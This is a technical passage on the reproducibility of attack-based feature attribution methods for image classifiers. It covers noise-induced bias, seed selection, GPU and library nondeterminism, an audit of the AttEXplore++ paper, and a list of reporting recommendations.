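Each AttEXplore step adds $\eta|\bar g|$ to the map, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar g$ the averaged gradient, so noise gives positive credit even to a pixel whose gradient averages zero. The amount is easiest to calculate in units of the standard deviation of one copy's gradient. With $N$ copies, $\bar g$ for such a pixel is roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt N$, and its average absolute value is

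$$\mathbb{E}|\bar g|=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}\approx\frac{0.8}{\sqrt N}$$

This is 0.18 for 20 copies and 0.08 for 100. The irrelevant pixel receives $\eta$ times that much credit at every step. The next table uses the same units and gives the average measured value for pixels with larger true gradients.

| True average gradient | 1 copy | 20 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
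| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Strong pixels keep nearly their correct value, but weak pixels become hard to distinguish from irrelevant ones. If 5% of the pixel values have a true gradient of 1 and the rest have 0, the irrelevant pixels together receive 77% of the credit with 20 copies and 60% with 100. The heatmap may still look right, because each irrelevant pixel is much dimmer than a relevant one, but a statement such as "a quarter of the credit falls on the dog" would be badly wrong.

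The ranking can also change if some pixels have noisier gradients than others. With 20 copies, an irrelevant pixel with a noise of 2 units gets an average score of 0.36, while a pixel with a true gradient of 0.3 and a noise of 0.5 gets 0.30. Averaging 1,000 finished maps would make this wrong order more consistent, because the bias is part of the expected map. SmoothGrad avoids this problem by averaging the signed gradients before any absolute value is taken.

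Using more copies per step reduces the bias, and either of two changes would remove it for these pixels. The first is to assign credit with a fresh gradient at the current image, as AGI does. Zhu, Chen and colleagues mention this option but chose the averaged gradient. With a fresh gradient, noise in the step direction would give an irrelevant pixel positive credit as often as negative credit, and averaging over runs would cancel it. The second is to split the copies, using half for the direction and half for the credit. Either change produces a different method, whose maps can contain negative values and which would need its own tests.

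The bias follows from the printed equations. A program that computes the step and the credit from separate random draws wouldn't have it, so users of the released code should check the line that multiplies the two. The AttEXplore+ formula also uses one gradient for both the step and the credit, so the same check applies to its versions with DIM, SIA and GRA.

### When smoothing makes two networks look alike

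Bansal and colleagues found a different drawback of smoothing, which is that it can make one network's map resemble another's. They compared SmoothGrad maps for a standard ResNet-50, made with 50 to 800 draws, with the plain gradient of ResNet-R, the adversarially trained version. The maps became more similar as the number of draws increased, and their structural similarity rose to about 1.4 times that between the two networks' plain gradients. The trend held for three similarity measures and two pairs of networks.

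They warn that smoothing can mislead users into thinking the networks reason alike. The warning is fair, but part of the increase in similarity has a harmless cause. Random noise in a map lowers its similarity to any other map, so removing the noise raises the similarity even if the expected map stays the same. Going from 50 to 800 draws at a fixed $\sigma$ only removes noise. Going from the plain gradient to SmoothGrad, however, replaces the network's gradient with that of a blurred version of the network, which may well have more in common with ResNet-R.

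A stable smoothed map can show features that many networks share while obscuring features specific to the network being studied. Someone who wants to know why that network made an error may need those specific features. Comparing the map with one made the same way for a second network, or for a network with randomised weights, would show how much of it is specific to the first.

### Sampling more classes in AGI

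For AGI, the natural way to reduce the randomness is to use more false classes. Pan and colleagues tested four sample sizes on 1,000 ImageNet images:

| False classes per map | InceptionV3 insertion | InceptionV3 deletion | ResNet152 insertion | ResNet152 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.503 | 0.043 | 0.475 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 0.532 | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.056 |
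| 20 | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

The insertion score was still growing steadily at 20 classes, so the data don't quite support their conclusion that it converges. They base this on InceptionV3, where each additional class raises insertion by about 0.014 between 1 and 10 classes, but only by about 0.003 between 10 and 20. The gain per doubling is constant, however. Going from 5 to 10 classes and from 10 to 20 each adds 0.029 on InceptionV3 and 0.014 on ResNet152. Deletion got slightly worse.

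Sampling theory gives an estimate of the run-to-run variation. Let $S$ be the standard deviation of a pixel's credit across all 999 single-class maps. The average over $k$ different classes then has a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt k}\sqrt{1-\frac{k}{999}}$$

This is 22% of $S$ for 20 classes, 9% for 100, 3% for 500, and zero for all 999. One run with 200 classes leaves 6.3%, slightly less than the 7.0% left by averaging ten runs with 20 classes each, because separate runs can repeat classes. AGI users therefore do better to enlarge the list than to average separate runs.

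A fixed list of 20 classes removes the run-to-run variation, but if the list was drawn at random, its typical error is still 22% of $S$. A fixed list is nevertheless a good choice for comparing many images, because it uses the same alternatives for every image.

### Deterministic paths and adversarially trained networks

Without its random start, PGD becomes BIM, which is deterministic and had worse insertion and deletion scores than PGD on all five networks. MIG is a stronger deterministic choice. It had the best insertion score of the nine tested attacks on Inception-v3, VGG16 and ViT-B/16.

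Another option is Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG), which uses an attack only to find the endpoint of a straight path. Wang and colleagues run several attacks and keep the adversarial example closest to the image. The endpoint can still vary, but more random starts bring it closer to a fixed target, the nearest point on the boundary. Extra starts may not stabilize the endpoint when two boundary points in different directions are almost equally near the image.

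On 1,500 ImageNet images and a standard ResNet50, 54% of BIG's credit fell inside the box around the object, compared with 48% of AGI's. On an adversarially trained ResNet50, the figures were 74% and 64%. AGI's bent path therefore has no clear advantage by this measure, though Wang and colleagues concede that the boxes are an imperfect guide to what a network uses.

ERIG avoids random draws by damping the weights along an ordinary path. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* splits the effect of a small input change into two parts. One comes from the change in the model's output along the path, and its bound doesn't depend on ERIG's temperature $\tau$. The other comes from the change in the weights, and its bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$, so raising $\tau$ acts somewhat like raising $\sigma$ in SmoothGrad. The proof assumes that gradients change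 at a limited rate, which isn't true at the kinks of a ReLU network.

The two approaches also differ in quality, but papers disagree about which is better. In the ERIG paper, SmoothGrad has the lowest insertion score of six methods on all six networks. On ResNet101, it scores 0.183 and Integrated Gradients scores 0.395. Zhu and colleagues report the opposite order on all five networks they tested, and on MaxViT-T SmoothGrad scores 0.643, higher than AttEXplore++ at 0.637. The implementations may differ, so a user can't assume from either paper that SmoothGrad will help or hurt.

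Changing the network is the most drastic option. When Bansal and colleagues added noise to the input, the rank correlation of plain gradients was about 36 times as high for adversarially trained networks as for standard ones. SmoothGrad maps for the adversarially trained networks were nearly identical however many draws were used. For LIME, which hides whole patches of the image, the benefit was inconsistent.

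Some evidence suggests that the choice of path matters less on adversarially trained networks. Wang and colleagues found that the average distance between Integrated Gradients and AGI maps was 13.5 on a standard ResNet50 but between 0.4 and 1.2 on three adversarially trained ones. The distances aren't scaled by the magnitude of the maps, so smaller gradients may account for part of the drop.

Robust training greatly reduced accuracy in Bansal and colleagues' study. ImageNet accuracy was 56% for ResNet-R against 76% for the standard ResNet-50, and 51% for the robust GoogLeNet against 69% for the standard one. More importantly, a stable explanation of the robust network doesn't explain the standard one. Robust training makes sense when someone is still deciding which network to deploy, but it can't stabilize the explanation of a decision that another network has already made.

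### Costs and how to divide them

Most of the computing time goes into gradients, so counting them gives a rough comparison:

| Method and settings | Gradients per image | Random variation |
|---|---|---|
| ERIG, 200 points on the path | 200 | None |
| SmoothGrad on the plain gradient, 50 draws | 50 | 14% of one draw's |
| SmoothGrad around a 200-point path method, 50 draws | 10,000 | 14% of one draw's |
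| AttEXplore, 10 steps, 20 copies | 200 | That of a single run |
| AttEXplore, average of 47 such runs | 9,400 | 15% of a single run's |
| AGI, 20 classes, up to 20 steps | Up to 800 | 22% of the spread between classes |
| AGI, all 999 classes, up to 20 steps | Up to about 40,000 | None |

Running times are harder to predict. Zhu, Chen and colleagues report 47 images per second for AttEXplore, while Yavari and colleagues needed 0.292 seconds per image, about 14 times as long. For AGI, both papers report a little over one second per image. A short test on the user's own machine is more reliable than these published figures.

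A user who computes 2,000 gradients with AttEXplore can average ten runs with 20 copies per step or make one run with 200 copies per step. Both reduce chance variation by about the same factor, as long as the noise doesn't change the path much. But the single run has less bias, with 0.06 noise units of false credit per step instead of 0.18. Its path is also closer to the one the attack would take with unlimited copies, because a more accurate gradient has fewer wrong signs. However, a user can't tell from one run how much the next would differ. Five runs with 40 copies per step are a reasonable compromise, though their bias is still 0.13 noise units per step.

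Taking fewer steps can free some of the budget. In the AttEXplore paper, going from ten steps to five lowered the insertion score by less than 0.004 on each of the three networks and slightly improved the deletion score. The five-step method has a different expected map from the ten-step method, so a user should choose the number of steps before the pilot and keep it for all later runs.

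## Making an attack-based explanation reproducible by others

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a pneumonia classifier looks at the lungs. In an invented chest X-ray, the network can reach its diagnosis from a cloudy patch in the lung or from a metal marker that one clinic places in the corner of its pictures. Either is enough. A random attack-based method then splits the credit in one of two ways:

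| | Credit for the patch | Credit for the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 65% of runs | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 35% of runs | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Expected map | 0.29 | 0.19 |

A research team runs the method once, gets the more common map and reports that the network relies on the lung and hardly uses the marker. The claim about the marker is false, and it could lead the hospital to use the classifier at a clinic where healthy patients' X-rays also carry the marker.

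### Same file, same map, same conclusion

Someone trying to reproduce the team's result may want the same file from the same seed, the same map within a tolerance from other seeds, or the same conclusion about the network, such as that it hardly uses the marker.

As in the earlier coin example, the team's file can be exactly repeatable even though a second laboratory using its own seed has a 35% chance of getting the other map, and the conclusion is wrong whichever map that laboratory gets.

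Averaging lets different laboratories obtain the same map, within a tolerance. Their independent averages typically differ more from each other than from the expected map, so the tolerance for comparing two averages has to be about 1.4 times the error of each.

Two laboratories with the same average map can still draw different conclusions from it. One may read 0.29 against 0.19 as "mostly the lung", and the other may worry about the marker. They can settle this by running the classifier with the marker covered, then with the patch covered, then with both covered. In this example, the score stays high until both are covered, which shows that the marker alone is enough to keep it high. The test needs no random draws, but a covered X-ray is an unusual input, and the network may react to the cover.

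There seem to be no published cases of a single random run misleading doctors, but there is evidence that medical maps can be unreliable in related ways. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Li and Kalpathy-Cramer (2020) tested eight methods, and each failed at least one of their criteria. Most had worse repeatability and reproducibility than networks trained to locate the abnormality directly. Their repeatability test compares maps from separately trained networks of the same design, and their reproducibility test compares maps from different designs, so neither measures how a new seed changes the map of one trained network.

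### Fixed seeds and chosen seeds

Fixing the seed is good practice because it lets readers confirm that the published code produced the published figure, and it makes bugs easier to find. But it also hides instability, because every rerun returns the same map. If a colleague reran the X-ray team's program with ten different seeds, they would have a 99% chance of seeing the marker map at least once.

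Researchers can also use the seed to choose a result, even without being dishonest. A researcher may get a map that looks wrong, suspect a bug, change something, rerun the program and stop when the map looks right. If only 5% of runs give a particular convincing map, someone who tries 20 seeds still has a 64% chance of finding it. Others can then reproduce that map exactly from the published seed, even though 95% of other seeds wouldn't produce it.

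Choosing a seed by its quality score has a similar effect. The best of ten normally distributed scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For LIME on ResNet-50, the insertion score for one image had a standard deviation of 0.042 across seeds, so picking the best of ten seeds for each image would raise the average from 0.722 to about 0.787. Picking the best of ten seeds for a whole set of 1,000 images would raise it by only about 0.002, if the images vary independently. A paper should therefore state whether all images used the same seed. It is unknown how often attribution researchers choose among seeds.

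Other settings allow the same kind of selection. Bansal and colleagues produced twelve different maps for one "match stick" prediction by varying one common setting in each of four methods. An author who can choose both the settings and the seed can select from many maps.

The simplest protection is to choose the seeds, for example 0 to 49, before seeing any maps and to publish all the results. If the paper has room for only one map from a single run, the run closest to the average map is a fairer example than the most attractive one.

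Reproducibility also depends on where the program sets the seed. If the program sets it only once, at the start, the random numbers for the 57th image depend on how many it drew for the first 56. Running that image alone then gives a different map. Setting the seed again before each image avoids this. For AGI, authors can do even better by listing the 20 false classes, so that others can reuse them without needing the same random-number generator.

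### What a seed leaves open

Computers store most fractions only approximately and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, suppose a computer rounds to three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004, 0.004, −1.00 and −0.002, whose exact sum is 0.006. Adding from left to right gives −0.002, because 1.00 + 0.004 rounds back to 1.00 both times. Adding the two small positive numbers first gives 0.008, then 1.01 after adding 1.00, 0.01 after subtracting 1.00, and finally 0.008, which has the opposite sign from the first result.

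A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that a single device typically repeats its own results, but two generations of GPU may use different routines and therefore add in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism on one machine from bit-for-bit agreement across machines. Most explanations do not need bit-for-bit agreement, since a stated tolerance is enough to compare maps.

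Results can also depend on software versions. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) cites measurements by Pham and co-workers in which changing only the versions of CUDA and cuDNN, Nvidia's software for running neural networks on its GPUs, changed a model's accuracy on identical hardware. *Reproducibility* (2026), a guide for the neural-network library PyTorch, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds. Even on one machine, cuDNN may time several convolution routines and keep the fastest, which can differ between runs.

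Vision transformers rely on an operation called attention, for which PyTorch lists four routines. Three of them have a deterministic forward pass, which produces the prediction, but by default a non-deterministic backward pass, which produces the gradients. Two runs with the same seed can therefore produce identical predictions but different gradients, so comparing predictions won't reveal the problem. This matters especially for attribution, and it could affect even MIG, which uses no random numbers, when it is run on ViT-B/16.

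In PyTorch, a user can prevent most of this variation on one machine by seeding every random-number generator in the program, setting `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` and calling `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`. The last call stops the program with an error if an operation has no deterministic version. With `warn_only=True`, the three attention routines still run their usual non-deterministic code, so that option isn't a substitute. Deterministic routines are often slower.

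Batch size is easier to overlook, but according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), processing an input in a batch may not give exactly the same numbers as processing it alone. The same guide describes TF32, a faster number format that PyTorch uses by default for convolutions on Nvidia GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards. TF32 keeps only 10 bits of each input's fractional part, which gives about three decimal digits of precision, compared with about seven for ordinary 32-bit numbers. Zhu and colleagues used A100 cards, which belong to the Ampere generation, while Pan and colleagues used an older GTX 1080, which doesn't support TF32. The same PyTorch program could therefore run at different precisions on the two cards.

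Image preparation can cause much larger differences than any of these. Programs decode, resize and crop a photograph before the network receives it, and image libraries differ in how they blend neighbouring pixels. A difference of one grey level out of 255 is about 30,000 times the rounding step of a 32-bit number near 1. Publishing the prepared array along with the original photograph removes this source of variation.

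A correct prediction is also weak evidence that the numbers inside a network are stable. *Conservative & Aggressive NaNs Accelerate U-Nets for Neuroimaging* (2026) reports a test in which FastSurfer, a network that labels regions in brain scans, was run ten times with tiny random errors in the arithmetic. Many of its internal values were pure numerical noise, yet the labels remained accurate. The test didn't cover gradients, but adding the same kind of errors during an attack would show how much of an attribution map depends on rounding.

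### From the last digit to another path

The sign function can turn a rounding difference into a full step in the opposite direction. A slightly changed version of the earlier two-feature loss shows this:

$$L(x_1,x_2)=x_1+8x_1x_2-6x_2^2$$

The attack again starts at (0, 0) and takes two signed steps of 0.1. The starting gradient for $x_2$ is exactly zero, but a computer that adds up many cancelling terms may get a tiny positive or negative number instead.

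| Computed gradient for $x_2$ at the start | First step | Second step | Final map |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.0000001 | (+0.1, +0.1) | (+0.1, −0.1) | (0.28, 0.04) |
| 0 | (+0.1, 0) | (+0.1, +0.1) | (0.20, 0.08) |
| −0.0000001 | (+0.1, −0.1) | (+0.1, +0.1) | (0.12, 0.20) |

A difference in the seventh decimal place changes which feature ranks first. As before, the coarse steps exaggerate the effect.

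As a rough estimate, suppose the gradients of an image's 150,528 values are normally distributed, and two machines' results differ by a normal error whose standard deviation is $\delta$ times that of the gradients. For small $\delta$, the machines would then disagree about the sign of a fraction $\delta/\pi$ of the gradients.

| Source of the difference | Size relative to the gradients | Values with different signs in one step |
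|---|---|---|
| 32-bit rounding | 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| TF32 rounding | 0.001 | 48 |
| New random draws, 20 copies averaged | 0.22 in each run | about 15,000 |

The last row assumes that the noise in one copy's gradient is as large as the spread of the gradients. Rounding errors can also grow through the layers of a network, so the values in the first two rows may be too low. Still, for a method like AttEXplore, changing the seed should affect the results far more than changing the GPU. Rounding matters mainly when someone expects an identical file or calls a method deterministic.

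Very confident predictions are an exception. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, study attacks on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. While the prediction is still correct, the main part of the gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted class. If $p$ is 0.9999999, this factor is 0.0000001, slightly less than the largest rounding error they assume for 32-bit numbers, so in the worst case rounding can overwhelm the gradient. An attack like AttEXplore starts from the original prediction, so its first steps are the most vulnerable to this error.

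Yu and colleagues reduce the rounding error by dividing the network's scores by the gap between the two highest. They wanted to strengthen attacks rather than make maps more repeatable, and they didn't measure whether rounding makes two runs follow different paths. Dividing the scores also changes the loss that the attack increases, so using this method for attribution would produce a different map.

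Similar measurements for attribution maps seem to be missing, but image generators are a useful comparison because they also repeat a calculation many times, each step starting from the previous result. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six text-to-image models on three types of Nvidia GPU. They fixed the prompt and the seed, then compared the image a model generated alone with the one it generated in a batch. Repeating the same run always gave exactly the same image. Generating in a batch changed every image in nearly all configurations, except for the model HiDream-O1 in two of its three number formats.

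The size of the change varied greatly between models. With 16-bit numbers and 100 prompts, the average structural similarity between the two versions was 0.999 for FLUX 3 Klein and 0.977 for SDXL, but 0.598 for Emu3.5 and about 0.42 for Janus-Pro. FLUX and SDXL are diffusion models, which gradually turn noise into an image. Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro build an image from a sequence of discrete pieces and, in these runs, chose the highest-scoring piece each time. This plausibly explains their larger changes, because a tiny numerical difference can switch the choice, and every later choice depends on it. An attack with signed steps has the same weakness, since a tiny difference can flip a sign and affect later steps. Many attribution programs use 32-bit numbers, though, which should make such switches much rarer.

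A user can easily adapt the experiment by Conde and colleagues by computing one map four times with the same random draws: twice in exactly the same way, once inside a batch of eight, and once on a different GPU. If these maps are much closer to each other than maps from different seeds are, hardware is a minor concern for the averaged map.

### An audit of the AttEXplore++ paper

The AttEXplore++ paper is a good test case because Zhu and colleagues discuss reproducibility, report many settings and link to code. But someone trying to repeat their experiments would still have to guess a lot.

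| Topic | What the paper specifies | What a replicator has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 from ImageNet | Which ones, and how to resize and crop them |
| Networks | Five architectures | Which trained weights |
| Attack length | $T$ steps of size $\epsilon/T$ | The value of $T$ |
| Perturbation limit | $\epsilon = 16$ | The scale, presumably 0 to 255 |
| GRA | $\beta = 4.0$ | Number of neighbours, momentum, step-size adjustment |
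| MIG | The formula | Baseline, number of points on the line, momentum |
| Noise in AttEXplore | $\rho = 0.5$ | The value of $\sigma$ and the number of copies |
| Seeds | Seed 0 in two parameter sweeps, three seeds in the stability test | The three seeds, and the seed for the main results |
| Computer | Linux and two Nvidia A100 GPUs | Library versions, number format, batch size |

Some of these choices are easy to guess, and earlier papers suggest likely values for others. But if just seven of them had two plausible values each, there would be 128 possible versions of the experiment.

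The text also describes the diversity probability as privacy noise and $\beta$ as a step size. A replicator should instead treat the diversity probability as the chance of transforming the image and $\beta$ as the range for sampling neighbours. Using $\beta$ as a step size would multiply the gradient by 4 and leave out GRA's randomness.

The text also has the wrong attack as best on two models. In the text, MIG has the best insertion score on ResNet-50 (0.4348) and GRA has the best on ViT-B/16 (0.4977). In the results table, GRA is best on ResNet-50 (0.4377) and MIG is best on ViT-B/16 (0.4977), where GRA scored only 0.4096. A replicator should follow the experimental settings, which match the table. Using the attacks given in the text would make little difference on ResNet-50 but would lower the insertion score on ViT-B/16 by almost a fifth.

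The VGG16 mismatch mentioned earlier, where the settings specify GRA but the scores are MIG's, is harder to resolve. On MaxViT-T, AttEXplore++ has an insertion score of 0.6368 and a deletion score of 0.1750 in the main results, while GRA, supposedly the same method, has scores of 0.6363 and 0.1760 in the comparison of attacks. The paper doesn't explain these small differences, but they could come from a different seed, in which case they would show how much the average scores vary between runs.

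The headline improvement is also difficult to check. Zhu and colleagues report an average gain of 7.57% over AttEXplore, with 8.17% on the three convolutional networks and 6.36% on the two transformers. Averaging over all five networks gives 7.45%. The published 7.57% results only if the convolutional average gets twice the weight of the transformer average, and their 32.62% gain over all competing methods follows the same pattern. The insertion scores in the table give an average relative gain of about 10% over AttEXplore. AttEXplore++ outperforms AttEXplore in each of these calculations, but someone replicating the work wouldn't know which figure to aim for.

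According to the abstract, the code is available at an anonymous address of the kind used during peer review, but according to the introduction, it will be released later. The address doesn't identify a fixed version, and the code there can change or disappear. Anyone who uses it should save a dated copy and check it for the missing values before running anything. A permanent archive is safer. Conde and colleagues, for example, put their generated images on Zenodo, which gives each deposit a permanent identifier.

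### What to report

A paper that relies on a random attack-based map should give its readers the following:

1. Every random draw, with its distribution, parameters, units and place in the algorithm. The name of a method isn't enough, because the same name can cover both a random and a deterministic version.
2. The attack's loss, number of steps, step size, limit and stopping rule, along with the share of runs in which the prediction changed. The endpoint replaces the baseline, so a map from a failed attack explains something different.
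3. The number of runs and the rule for choosing seeds, including whether the authors chose them before seeing the maps. This is the only item that protects against selection.
4. The spread between individual maps, next to any average quality scores. Average scores can remain stable while the maps change.
5. The averaged map, with uncertain pixels marked.
6. For comparisons between methods, the results for each image and seed, with the same images and the same list of seeds for every method. Differences in image difficulty then cancel, and nobody can give their own method a luckier seed.
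7. The exact code version, trained weights, prepared input and raw maps, plus library versions, GPU model, number format and batch size.

Using the same seed for two methods doesn't necessarily give them the same noise. GRA and DIM use random numbers for different purposes, and MIG uses none. In such comparisons, most of the benefit comes from using the same images.

Showing how often each pixel ranks in the top 5% represents the uncertain pixels better than an error bar on the average. With 1,000 runs, the average X-ray map would be very precise, even though any single run could still show either region. The program could use solid colour for pixels that rank in the top 5% in at least 90% of runs and hatching for those that do so in 10% to 90%. The patch and the marker would both appear hatched, whereas a plain average would make it look as if both received moderate credit in every run.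 Testing whether each pixel's credit differs from zero wouldn't work for AttEXplore, because its credits can't be negative.

The July 2026 checklist by Sarpong and Commey covers feature attribution in general. Its ten items include the output the map explains, the baseline, the path, the mathematical properties of the method, a test with randomised weights or data, and known failure modes. An attack-based study needs these too. For instance, it should state whether the map explains a probability or a loss, and whether the authors took absolute values or rescaled the colours before drawing the heatmap.

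In their seventh item, they ask for sample sizes, seeds, variance estimates and signs of convergence "where feasible". This covers much of the list above, but not how the seeds were chosen. In their ninth, they ask for at least one measure of stability and accept either max sensitivity or a variance. A study could therefore satisfy the ninth item by changing the image slightly, without changing the seed. None of the ten items covers library versions, hardware or batch size.

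The checklist also has no worked example of a random method. One example uses an exact calculation for decision trees and the other uses Integrated Gradients, so neither has seeds to report. In discussing open problems, Sarpong and Commey describe attribution methods as deterministic functions of the model and the input, which isn't true of methods that draw random numbers. They offer the checklist as a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and these additions would fit into it easily.

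For the chest X-ray, the team could report in a few sentences that it ran seeds 0 to 49, that the patch received more credit than the marker in 32 runs and less in 18, and that their average shares were 0.29 and 0.19. Another laboratory could then expect a 50% to 76% chance that a single run would favour the patch (the 95% confidence interval for 32 out of 50). The team would also report that covering either region left the diagnosis unchanged, so the hospital would know that the marker alone can trigger it.
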